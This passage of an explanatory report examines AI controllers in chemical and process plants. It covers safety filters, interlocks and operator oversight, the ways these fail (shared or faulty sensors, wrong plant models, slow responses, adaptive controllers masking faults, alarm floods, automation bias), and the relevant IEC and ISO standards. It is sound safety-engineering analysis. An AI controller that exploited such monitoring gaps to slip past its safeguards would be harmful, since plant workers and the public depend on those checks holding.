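Some engineers would keep AI out of control loops wherever conventional control works, because conventional control is easier to predict. CISA warns that problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice them. Even the team at ENEOS Materials did not want to replace conventional loops that already worked well, its manager Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa conference in 2026. The team looked for a process that still needed frequent manual adjustment and had a clear objective and useful data.

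Others accept AI as an adviser, at least at the start. In April 2026, Evonik and the US company Imubit began a pilot in Singapore (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). Imubit's models give operators and engineers information about catalyst life and possible operating changes, but do not control anything. An Imubit manager said this allows an informed assessment before anyone considers going further. Imubit has a commercial interest in that next step because its product can progress from advice to automation.

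The main argument for direct control is that operators have to do a lot of work to follow an AI's advice. Google's operators said that carrying out the AI's recommendations required too much effort and supervision, and asked for the same savings without it. In Yokkaichi, an adjustment every 15 minutes meant 96 a day, and staff there say that the AI operates the two valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. ENEOS and Preferred Networks add that experienced operators are becoming scarce in Japan and that automation can prevent some operator mistakes.

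These three positions can be combined, as they were at Yokkaichi, which left working loops alone, used the AI as an adviser for six months, and then let it act within limits that it could not change. Letting an AI act is reasonable only if something independent of it can detect and stop a dangerous state in time. A level sensor and a shut-off valve can do this for a tank. On Bayer's residue treater, nothing could have caught a dangerous methomyl concentration in time, because the laboratory results came too late. If an AI had been choosing the feed there, it should have been limited to advice.

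## How can runtime enforcement itself fail?

An interlock or safety filter is meant to protect the plant when design-time assumptions are wrong, but it depends on such assumptions itself. Before the plant runs, engineers choose its limits, its plant model and the largest disturbance it must withstand. If any of these choices is wrong, the safeguard can fail even if it is independent of the AI.

Even supporters of runtime enforcement accept much of this objection. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the runtime layer as using existing design-time evidence, with thresholds from testing and safety properties from verification, and producing no new evidence of that kind. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* makes a similar point about software that keeps a damaged aircraft flying. Certifying any such software requires assumptions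 about the damage, and outside those assumptions simulations give only weak assurance. Useful assumptions are almost impossible to state, because a broken piece of wing may have come off cleanly or may still be attached and flapping.

Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" A second enforcer could check the first, and a third could check the second, without end. The usual answer is to make the first enforcer simple enough to verify. The tank's filter relies on the floor area, the maximum inflow, the valve's delay and closing time, the sensor error, and the time between checks. An engineer could measure all six on the real tank in a day or two, but nobody can check a neural network's thousands of parameters this way. The filter's proof also stays valid when the company installs a new AI model.

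This is a good reply, but it holds only if the proof covers every command the equipment can carry out, as the tank's does, and not just the commands the present AI tends to send. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that doesn't meet this condition. It checks a learned barrier function, and its results depend on that function and the controller together, so a new controller would need new evidence.

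The new AI must also keep the process where the plant model is accurate. If engineers fitted the model to data from 60 to 80 °C and the new AI saves energy by running at 95 °C, the filter's proof may no longer apply, even though its code is unchanged. Determining which assumptions and evidence a controller update invalidates is an open research problem, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026). An engineer can check the assumptions for a tank in minutes, but a robot or a refinery unit may take much longer.

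Hobbs and colleagues advise against an enforcer if a simple controller would do the job, or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, because the enforcer adds parts that can fail and more evidence to produce. Attackers may also target safety controllers, so each added device needs its own protection.

### Faulty and shared sensors

The tank's filter hands control to the backup at a reading of 2.28 m, which allows for a sensor error of 0.02 m. If deposits make the sensor read 0.10 m too low, the real level at that moment is 2.38 m. It can rise another 0.05 m before the next check and 0.65 m while the valve responds and closes. The level can therefore reach 3.08 m even though the filter calculated everything correctly.

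Software can catch some of these faults by checking whether readings are physically plausible. The tank's operating domain allows an outflow of at most 0.08 cubic metres per second. At an inflow of 0.10, the level must rise by at least 0.01 m per second, so a reading that stays constant for 10 seconds shows that the sensor is stuck. At an inflow of 0.05, the check can't detect a stuck sensor, because an equal outflow would also keep the level constant.

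Engineers then have to decide what the enforcer should do when it detects a fault. The F-16's ground-collision system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation system it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An alert pilot can still fly the aircraft without the system. The tank needs the opposite rule, since the safest action without a reliable level reading is to close the inlet.

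A backup cannot help if it depends on the sensor that failed. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that updates a fallback plan at every step, using only a separate set of measurements. If a monitor detects that the main position estimate has become too inaccurate, the controller follows the latest plan, which reaches a safe region within a fixed number of steps. The controller is only guaranteed to reach that region if the monitor detects the fault and the second set of measurements is reliable.

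Extra sensors add less protection if one cause can disable several of them. Suppose two level sensors each miss a high level 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it one time in 10,000. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, such as a sticky deposit on both, they both miss it slightly more than one time in 1,000. A third sensor of the same type would barely improve this figure, because the deposit would affect that one too.

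Identical copies of software contain identical mistakes, so they can fail in the same way. According to *GURU* (2026), which cites Liu and Ma's work on digital controls in the nuclear industry, such faults are the main common-cause concern there, and the established defence is to use different designs. If a tank filter lets through a bad command, a second computer running the same filter would let it through too, but a mechanical float switch would probably still stop it.

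An AI's estimate of its own uncertainty is also a poor substitute for an independent check. *GURU* notes that these estimates become less reliable when the data differ from the training data, which is when the check matters most.

### A wrong plant model

A filter's guarantee depends on its plant model, but engineers can allow for some deviation, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, by adding a disturbance to the model:

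d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*₁(*x*)*u* + *g*₂(*x*)*w*.

Here *x* is the state of the process, *u* is the command, and *w* is a disturbance that can take any value in a set *W*. The filter passes only commands that keep the process safe for every *w* in *W*. For the tank, *w* could be the outflow and *W* the range from 0 to 0.08 cubic metres per second.

But engineers have to choose *W* in advance. If a driver connects a hose to the inlet that is missing from the drawing and pumps in 0.02 cubic metres per second, the effect is the same as a negative outflow, which is outside *W*. If the outlet is blocked, the level keeps rising by 0.01 m per second after the filter closes the main inlet, because the filter has no control over the hose. A lower threshold would only delay the overflow.

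A simulation in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) shows what can happen without a margin for model error. Three controllers had to return a system to its safe set from *h* = −1.35, where a negative *h* means the system is outside the set. The first was given the system's true parameters. The second estimated them during the run and kept a margin for the remaining uncertainty. The third had no margin.

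| Controller | First enters the safe set after | *h* after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true parameters | 0.64 s | 1.20 |
| Learns, with a margin | 0.53 s | 1.18 |
| No margin | 0.71 s | −5.32 |

The third controller entered the safe set almost as quickly as the others, but then left it and ended up much further outside than it had started. A test that stopped after one second might have missed this failure.

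A monitor can also check the model while the plant runs. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) derives monitors that compare the system's behaviour with the model, allowing for sensor errors and imprecise actuators. It proves that a fallback can restore safety after a violation, provided the system follows the model's equations again afterwards. That assumption is reasonable for a temporary disturbance, such as a gust of wind, but not for a lasting change, such as a hose that stays connected.

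*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring* describes a monitor that needs no model of the system. At each step, the monitor evaluates the learned barrier function, and it raises an alarm when the values provide enough statistical evidence against the certificate. One experiment used a robot arm controlled by an AI that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Without intervention, the arm left the safe region in 83 of 180 runs with faults. None of the fault-free runs caused an alarm. An alarm stops the arm and locks its brakes, leaving the task unfinished.

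*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold for a simplified model, guarantees that hold for bounded disturbances, and evidence from hardware tests. It argues that the three should not all be called "safe" without qualification. A supplier that calls a filter "proven safe" should therefore state the model and disturbances the proof covers.

### Acting too late

An enforcer with perfect sensors and a perfect model can still fail if it acts too late. IEC 61508 defines process safety time as the time from a failure in the process or its controls to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act, according to *Process Safety Time* by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. IET's *SIF Response Time Calculations* (2026) states that the safety function's response time must not exceed the process safety time.

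Engineers disagree about when to start timing. In a briefing note, InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, starts when the measurement reaches the trip point, because the time of the original failure may be unknown.

PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a magazine for refinery engineers, gives an example in which spray water keeps steam at 230 °C and the pipe downstream has a design temperature of 280 °C. In a simulation of complete spray water failure, the steam reaches 280 °C after 44 seconds, but the pipe wall takes 6 minutes 56 seconds. The engineers chose a 5-minute delay before the trip acts.

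| Time counted from | Time until the pipe wall reaches 280 °C |
|---|---|
| Loss of the spray water | 6 min 56 s |
| Steam reaching 280 °C | 6 min 12 s |
| End of the 5-minute delay | 1 min 12 s |

Only the last figure is the time available for the safety function to act. An engineer who used the first figure could approve a valve that was almost six minutes too slow. The consultancy Kenexis says the IEC 61511 committee is retiring the term "process safety time" because people have used it so inconsistently. The replacement, "maximum equipment response time", is a limit the equipment must meet.

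Equipment also responds more slowly as it ages, as with the tank's worn valve. InstMC warns that fouling can make valves stick and sensors respond more slowly, so the margin has to last as long as the equipment is in service. If the tank's valve slowed by one second a year, it would use up a margin of 0.10 m in four years.

The software can also cause delays. *CIPS* (2026) notes that runtime enforcement methods typically assume that monitoring is instantaneous or happens at a fixed rate, and it calculates how long a monitor may wait between checks. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) automates two related proofs: that checks are frequent enough, and that the system can return to a lower risk level within a given time. The tank's filter assumes one check a second. If an overloaded computer checked only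 every five seconds, the level could rise by 0.25 m between checks instead of 0.05 m, and the tank would need walls 3.20 m high. An outdated copy of the plant's state has much the same effect as a late check.

An enforcer can gain time by acting on a forecast. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) tested this on a full-size autonomous racecar whose normal driving mode had no safety certificate. A monitor predicted the car's path and scheduled a switch to a certified recovery mode 0.93 seconds before a forecast violation. The car's median deviation from its intended state, on a combined measure, was 0.38 before the switches and 0.04 after the recoveries. Between switches, nothing restricted the normal mode. But the monitor used predictions from the car's own driving software, so an error in them could also have delayed the switch.

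### When there is no safe state to retreat to

An aeroplane in flight cannot stop as a car usually can, so Hobbs and colleagues use a holding circle as the aeroplane's safe state. A spacecraft can use a safe orbit. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly treats a safe stop as a manoeuvre with its own goal, which requires more than suppressing the current command.

Some chemical processes can reach a safe state after a failure only if the controller has prepared for it. Suppose a reactor runs at 80 °C and must not exceed 130 °C, and reacting a full charge of reactant without cooling would raise the temperature by 200 °C. If cooling fails with a quarter of the charge unreacted, the remaining reaction adds 50 °C and the temperature just reaches the limit. If more than a quarter is unreacted, closing the feed is not enough to keep the temperature within the limit. The enforcer would have to limit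 the unreacted material while the temperature was still normal, which requires a measurement or reliable estimate of the amount.

Retreating from one hazard can also create another. Suppose a second vessel feeds the tank and both are nearly full. Closing the valve between them protects the tank but may overfill the vessel. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same conflict in an aircraft about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. One design deals with the more critical threat first, which may take the aircraft into the forbidden airspace. A single enforcer that covers both limits can search for a manoeuvre that stays within both, but it takes more time and money to develop. In the plant, such a solution may not exist unless the designers have provided somewhere else for the liquid to go.

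A shutdown also means that the plant has to start up again later, and start-ups can be dangerous. Bayer's residue treater exploded during one.

### Nuisance trips

A nuisance trip is an intervention when there was no danger. Even a very accurate enforcer can cause many of them because it makes so many checks. An enforcer that checks once a second makes about 31.5 million checks a year. If one in a million wrongly triggers a trip, the plant has about 32 nuisance trips a year. If a real danger arises once a year, about 97% of all trips are nuisance trips.

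Engineers can reduce false trips by requiring several sensors to agree, but this may make the enforcer miss real dangers. In the table, each sensor independently misses a danger 1% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time.

| The enforcer trips when | Missed dangers | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alarms (only one fitted) | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors alarms | 0.01% | 2% |
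| Both of two sensors alarm | 2% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors alarm | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last arrangement improves both figures, but a shared cause can undo that improvement too. Another remedy is to delay the trip. In PTQ's steam line, the delay gives the spray water five minutes to come back but uses up most of the time available for the safety function.

The developers of the F-16 system took nuisance trips so seriously that they ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To define a nuisance in measurable terms, the developers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that an automatic recovery would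 not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

That late start suits a fighter pilot who often flies low on purpose. How readily an enforcer should intervene depends on how much harm each kind of mistake could do. Hobbs and colleagues compare the aircraft with a lift, where doors that reopen unnecessarily are a minor annoyance but doors that close on a passenger could injure them. The choice is harder for a tank that supplies a reactor with coolant, since both an overflow and an unnecessary closure could injure someone. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends that evaluations report false alarms, delays, margins and successful recoveries as well as completed tasks. An enforcer that prevents accidents by stopping the plant unnecessarily would score poorly on these measures.

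### Controllers that adapt

Some controllers adjust themselves during operation to compensate for wear and faults, which can hide these problems from a monitor. Suppose the tank's inlet valve partly jams and delivers only half the flow that the AI commands. An adaptive AI that needs an inflow of 0.04 cubic metres per second learns to command 0.08, and the level stays at 2.0 m. A monitor that measures only the level doesn't detect the fault. If the valve then comes free, the inflow doubles and the level starts to rise by 0.02 m per second. The filter can still prevent an overflow, but only if the damaged valve closes as quickly as the filter assumes. A monitor that compared each command with the flow meter would have detected the fault as soon as the valve jammed.

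Monitors can also make the opposite mistake and stop a controller that is about to recover. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) studied this problem in the Basilisk spacecraft simulator. Its controller infers actuator faults during operation, such as an actuator that starts pushing in the wrong direction. Within the range of faults covered in training, it recovered from 97.8% of these reversals and 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered from none, and the best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the strength faults.

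A shield enforced nine rules on a spacecraft, and a computer-checked proof covered the predictions it used. But a version that switched to a safe hold and stayed there could still suppress a controller that was capable of recovering. Shojaei added a recovery deadline, which gives the controller time to adapt and lets the shield intervene if the controller has not recovered by then. With the deadline, the controller remained autonomous 94.5% of the time, and the shield still caught failures to recover.

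The deadline comes from a statistical method called split-conformal prediction. In a simple version, engineers time the controller's recovery in, say, 99 test runs and use the 95th shortest time as the deadline. If the next fault comes from the same mix of conditions as the tests, recovery has at most a 5% chance of taking longer. The method requires representative tests but no model of the spacecraft. Even a retrained version of Shojaei's controller succeeded in only 57% to 67% of cases beyond the range of faults used in training, and four times as much data from within the original range made it worse.

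The deadline also depends on how quickly this particular controller recovers. Engineers would have to measure the recovery time again after retraining, so they lose the advantage of an enforcer that is independent of the AI. The process must also be able to stay safe until the deadline. At full inflow with a blocked outlet, the tank goes from 2.0 m to overflowing in 20 seconds, so a 40-second recovery deadline would be useless there even if it were statistically sound.

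### When the AI triggers the safety system more often

Many processes are cheapest to run close to a limit. A controller that saves energy by operating there leaves less room for disturbances, so the safety system has to act more often, and accidents become more frequent even if every safeguard works as specified.

Suppose a shut-off valve fails on 0.5% of demands. If there is one demand every 10 years, the expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one accident in 2,000 years. If the AI causes one demand a year, the rate is 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 a year, or one accident in 200 years. The calculation assumes that demands and valve failures are independent. If a stuck sensor gives a false reading to both the AI and the safety system, the accident rate will be higher.

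This formula applies only when demands are infrequent, known as low demand, and published definitions set different limits. HSE's limit of one demand a year also appears in IEC 61511, according to NTNU and SINTEF, two Norwegian research organisations. Electropedia's *mode of operation (SIL)*, from the IEC's online dictionary, adds that demands must be no more than twice as frequent as tests of the safety function. *Mode (Low Demand)*, from the certification company exida, requires less than one demand in every two test intervals. With yearly tests, one demand in 10 years is low demand by all three definitions. One demand a year just meets the first two but is twice exida's limit. Kenexis calls the one-year threshold technically wrong and argues that the limit should be based on testing frequency.

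Testing matters because it limits how long a hidden fault lasts. If the valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and the plant tests it every year, a fault lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, so the valve is out of order 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of the time. If the plant also repairs the valve after an accident, each fault can cause at most one accident, so accidents happen at most once in 100 years on average. With 12 demands a year, the simple formula wrongly predicts one about every 17 years.

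A better estimate counts only the faults that meet a demand before the next test. If *λ* is the number of faults a year, *d* the number of demands a year and *T* the years between tests, and both faults and demands occur at random, the accident rate is approximately

*λ* × [1 − (1 − e^(−*dT*)) ÷ (*dT*)].

| Demands a year | Years between accidents, simple formula | Years between accidents, better estimate |
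|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 | about 2,070 |
| 1 | 200 | about 270 |
| 2 | 100 | about 180 |
| 12 | 17 | about 110 |

As demands become more frequent, the accident rate approaches the valve's own failure rate. The standards therefore switch to a different measure for high demand, the rate of dangerous failures per hour. In *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, Omron treats this rate as equal to the accident rate.

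The switch from the low-demand to the high-demand scale can also lower the valve's safety integrity level (SIL). A failure probability of 0.5% per demand meets SIL 2 on the low-demand scale. One failure in 100 years, or about 1.1 failures per million hours, meets only SIL 1 on the high-demand scale. If a new AI raises demands from one every 10 years to one a month, a safety function that met a SIL 2 requirement no longer does, even though the valve has not changed.

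## Can human operators hold the boundary?

An AI causes extra disturbances, and an operator can deal with some of them before the safety system has to act. According to HSE's *Control systems*, operator action typically fails on 1 demand in 10, and at best on 1 in 100. If the shut-off valve that fails on 0.5% of demands faces one demand a year, an accident happens about every 200 years. If an operator handles nine disturbances in ten first, the valve faces one demand in 10 years and the interval between accidents rises to 2,000 years, which makes up for the extra demands from the AI. An operator who handles only half raises it to 400 years.

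To hold the boundary, the operator has to do the same job as a safety filter and finish it before the process leaves the safe set. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) divides the job into four steps: detect, understand, decide and act.

### How much time does an operator need?

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, report drills at three companies in which a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing a critical alarm and timed the response. Operators had 10 to 30 minutes to respond, depending on the alarm, and average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes. Nobody failed in the 98 drills listed, which puts the failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, if all the drills are comparable. But operators didn't have to detect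 the alarm themselves, and there was no real emergency. Bridges, Dowell and Massello still credit an operator with no better than 1 failure in 10.

For planning, Bridges and colleagues allow an operator 5 minutes to decide in a simple unit and 10 in a complex one. They cite older data from nuclear control rooms, where the chance of a correct diagnosis was 90% with 10 minutes and 99% with 40. They want the time allowed for a response to be at most half the process safety time, which is how long the process takes to become dangerous. If an operator needs 1 minute to notice an alarm, 5 to decide and 5 to act, the process safety time must therefore be at least 22 minutes. The EEMUA guideline that Akintoye and Harrow use sets a similar minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for safety alarms.

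Many processes are faster than that:

| Process | Time available |
|---|---|
| Tank at full inflow with a blocked outlet, from an alarm at 2.0 m to the last moment for ordering the valve to close | 7 seconds |
| Geismar reboiler, from hot water to rupture | About 3 minutes |
| PTQ's steam line, from loss of spray water until the pipe wall reaches its design temperature | About 7 minutes |
| Buncefield, from the stuck gauge to the overflow | 2.5 hours |
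| Bayer's residue treater, from the rise in temperature to the explosion | About 4 hours |

Akintoye and Harrow simulated three hazards in the design of a xylene distillation column: an overheated compressor, excess pressure and a low liquid level. In each case, the time between the alarm and the design limit was well below 20 minutes, so they could not count the operator's response as a safeguard.

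Engineers can slow a process down to give people more time, but this may greatly reduce production. Limiting how fast the AI can raise the tank's inflow gave the operator about two and a half minutes. In the drills, the average response was faster than that for only two of the 12 alarms. To give an operator 10 minutes from an alarm at 2.0 m, engineers would have to cap the inflow at about 0.003 cubic metres per second, or 3% of what the valve can deliver.

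The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge reached much the same conclusion in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, they should not build the process.

### Noticing and understanding

Operators at Buncefield and Bayer had hours to act. At Buncefield, the alarms did not sound because the gauge was stuck. At Bayer, the operator thought the heat of a runaway reaction was coming from the heater. More time would not have helped unless someone had also checked another measurement.

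People are also poor at watching a process in which little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. She concludes that an automatic alarm must monitor the process, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails.

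Another problem is that operators can get more alarms than they can handle. Researchers at Louisiana State University gave students 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms per 10 minutes. Performance was the same at the four lower rates, according to Control Design, but *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) found a severe drop between 10 and 20. At the highest rate, the students responded faster to high-priority alarms by neglecting low-priority ones, as Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports. The sessions were short and the participants weren't professional operators, but the result fits IChemE's example of an alarm flood, which is more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. Real plants can far exceed this rate. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* mentions an Esso investigation that counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 118 every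 10 minutes.

Requests to approve an AI's commands add to this load. The same page gives EEMUA's benchmark for steady operation, an average of at most one alarm every 10 minutes. An AI that sends commands every five minutes, as Google's did, would produce two approval requests in that time even if nothing was wrong.

### Does AI advice help?

An AI can also reduce the operator's work by finding the fault and suggesting what to do. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested this on a simulated formaldehyde plant in *Managing the unexpected* (2025). They divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups. The first had a basic control screen. The second also had a system that prioritised alarms, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI that detected faults, described their likely consequences and listed recovery steps.

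In the two simpler scenarios, which involved tank pressure, the group with the AI reacted faster and restored the pressure sooner than the third group, but the share of people who failed did not differ significantly. In the hardest scenario, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during an alarm flood, and the AI made no significant difference to the outcome.

Prioritising alarms did reduce failures in that scenario compared with the basic screen, although the AI still helped operators least where they most needed help. The evidence for the reduction is fairly weak, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

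Operators can also get advice earlier. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, a Honeywell AI assistant predicted alarm incidents 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). That could double the time available for a response that needs 10 minutes, but it would not help with a fault that arises without warning.

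### When the advice is wrong

Relying too much on an automated adviser can lead to what *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* calls errors of commission and omission. An operator makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by doing nothing because the AI has not raised a warning. An assistant that usually predicts alarms could therefore make operators slower to spot the ones it misses.

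The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
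| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If plant operators did no better, they would reject between a fifth and just under half of an AI's wrong commands. That is much worse than the nine in ten that HSE considers typical for operator action. The comparison is rough, because a tank level is usually less ambiguous than a mammogram and an operator can often check a second instrument. But operators who see only the AI's recommendation and its explanation have no such check. According to the surgery paper, a fluent recommendation from a language model may also be especially persuasive. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested it directly.

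Approving a command can also make an operator less useful as a later safeguard. Bridges and colleagues do not count an operator as protection against an event that the same operator caused, because whatever led to the mistake, such as fatigue or a misunderstanding of the situation, may persist. By the same reasoning, a person who has just approved a bad command is poorly placed to catch its effects.

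### Losing practice

Bainbridge's central argument is that automation gives operators less practice in the skills they need to take over from it. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who has to step in when something unusual has happened and more skill than usual is needed.

She describes three things an operator loses. The first is manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again. The second is knowledge of how the process behaves, which also fades without use. The third is an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but in an emergency there isn't time for that.

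After more than four years of AI control at the distillation column in Yokkaichi, the person who takes over if the AI fails may not have set the column's two valves by hand for months, and newer staff may never have done it regularly. Bainbridge also worried about this second generation of operators, because the first automated plants benefited from skills that their operators had learned under manual control.

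Her paper draws on earlier studies and does not measure how fast skills fade in a control room. She suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. Plants can also avoid some of the problem by returning control to a conventional controller instead of a person, as Google did. This gives people time to work out what went wrong.

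### The case for people

People compared early runs with the results expected from the design and found that Bayer's first minimum temperature was too low, which no interlock could have detected.

People can also recognise a false alarm. Bridges and colleagues consider this a main advantage of human response over an automatic trip, because an operator who sees one sensor disagree with three others can keep the plant running. This avoids lost production and the risks of another start-up. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

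However, this ability is hard to rely on in a safety calculation. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for diagnosing a novel fault. Their method for estimating human error also multiplies the error rate by 10 when time is barely adequate and by 5 under extreme stress, and an unforeseen emergency is likely to involve both.

Operators may also be partly right about a limit and still make the plant more dangerous. Bayer's operators were probably right about the weak heater, but the plant needed a better heater or a new analysis, and they bypassed the interlock instead. Judging a limit takes time and information that a shift team rarely has during a start-up.

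### Approval, supervision and review

People can oversee an AI by approving each command, by supervising it with the power to stop it, or by reviewing its actions afterwards.

| Form of oversight | Suitable boundaries | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each command | Conditions on rare, separate actions that a person can check independently | Restart a line only after someone has looked at the machine | Frequent commands, or commands that only the AI's own data can justify |
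| Supervision with a power to stop | Limits that the process approaches slowly, with an independent alarm and a safe way to stop | Close the inlet of a large tank that takes hours to fill | Fast processes, alarm floods, faults without an alarm |
| Review afterwards | Limits where a single violation does little harm | Energy use, product quality, gradual wear | Anything that can injure someone the first time |

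Human approval seems to be the norm where AI helps manage industrial computer networks in Finland. Timo Lindfors of the IT supplier Advania told ETN that he knew of no Finnish plant where an AI changes the network without a person's consent. Staff first want to know what change the AI proposes, why, and what the risks are, and in some critical plants a second expert checks every change. Lindfors also wants the AI to provide a plan for undoing the change. That works for network settings but not for actions that can't be undone, such as mixing two chemicals. A command may also be out of date by the time two people have approved it.

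Supervision becomes harder as the AI gets better. Bainbridge asks how an operator can tell which of an AI's decisions to accept if the plant uses the AI because its decisions are better than the operator's. The operators in Yokkaichi who phoned to ask about stopping the AI could see that its behaviour was unusual, but not whether it was dangerous. Operators can judge the state of the process more easily than they can judge the AI's strategy, so their signal to intervene should be a level or temperature reading from a sensor that the AI does not use.

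The evidence favours automatic enforcement for any limit that protects people and that the process can cross in less than about 20 minutes. For slower processes, an operator who acts before the trip can be an additional safeguard, as in the calculation with the shut-off valve. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows plants to claim a risk reduction of more than 10 for an alarm and the operator's response, but then treats the combination as a safety instrumented system. Given the experiments on alarm load and wrong advice, few plants should rely on a reduction that large.

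Making the plant safer should also be quicker for operators than making it less safe. One person should be able to take control from the AI or tighten a limit at once, provided the change leads to a safe state. Raising a limit or bypassing an interlock should require a second person and a fresh analysis. Bayer's shared logins made these checks easy to avoid. Requiring them would slow production when a limit is too strict, but it gives people time to use their judgement. They could use some of that time to review how often the automatic limits cut the AI's commands and how often the safety system had to act. Companies with AI in control have not published these figures.

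## What do standards and law require?

So far, the companies that use AI to run equipment have mostly set the AI's limits themselves, but standards and laws restrict what they can choose. Before a plant runs, these texts can require evidence that it will stay within its limits. During operation, they can require equipment or people to keep it within them. Only some of these texts are binding, and the rest are advisory.

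### The functional safety standards

IEC 61508 and its counterpart for the process industry, IEC 61511, require both design-time and runtime enforcement. Before start-up, engineers have to analyse the hazards, assign each safety instrumented function a safety integrity level, and verify that the design achieves it. The function acts during operation, and the company has to keep testing and maintaining it. Neither standard is binding by itself, but a contract, regulator or law can make compliance compulsory.

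IEC 61511 lets a company run its process with a basic control system that does not meet the standard, provided the safety instrumented system is separate and independent enough that the control system cannot compromise it. The same rule would apply to an AI controller. Under the standard, a company can claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for protection inside the basic control system. To claim more, it must build the function as part of a safety instrumented system.

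This separation lets an assessor judge the safety system without understanding the AI. The assessor still needs to know how often the AI will push the process to the trip point, and a company installing a new kind of controller may have no data on that.

Putting AI inside the safety function is much harder to justify. The table of software techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, so a company that used it would have to defend the choice. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, states that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and that some forbid it. These standards prevent systematic failures mainly through careful specification, whereas the behaviour of a learned model comes largely from data.

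### Three ways to combine AI and safety functions

The technical report, TR 5469, covers three uses of AI. In the tank plant, an AI could decide when the trip closes the valve, which would make the AI part of the safety function. An AI could instead fill the tank while a conventional trip protects it. Or engineers could use an AI to help design the trip. Plants such as Yokkaichi use AI in the second way, with conventional interlocks protecting a column that an AI controls.

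How far engineers can apply the existing standards depends on the AI model. ISO/IEC considers compatibility with them easier to demonstrate if the model represents a known scientific relationship, and hard if the process is too complex to model scientifically. A system that keeps learning is also a problem because its behaviour "progressively moves away" from what engineers tested.

TR 5469 also describes a design for monitoring an AI and intervening. As Hess and colleagues present it, a backup system without AI takes over when a monitor finds a problem, much as in a switching safety filter. But this monitor also checks whether the plant still matches the assumptions that engineers made during development. On the tank, for example, it might check that the liquid is on the approved list. If the AI, the monitor and the backup share a sensor, a wrong reading could still affect all three.

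TR 5469 informs engineers but sets no requirements, which a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add. Part 1 will contain requirements for the same three uses, and engineers will apply it together with the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a summary by the German standards body DIN. Part 2 offers guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples. The series is not finished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* had reached the committee draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A company that wants to cite requirements written for AI in safety functions therefore still has to work from drafts.

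### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

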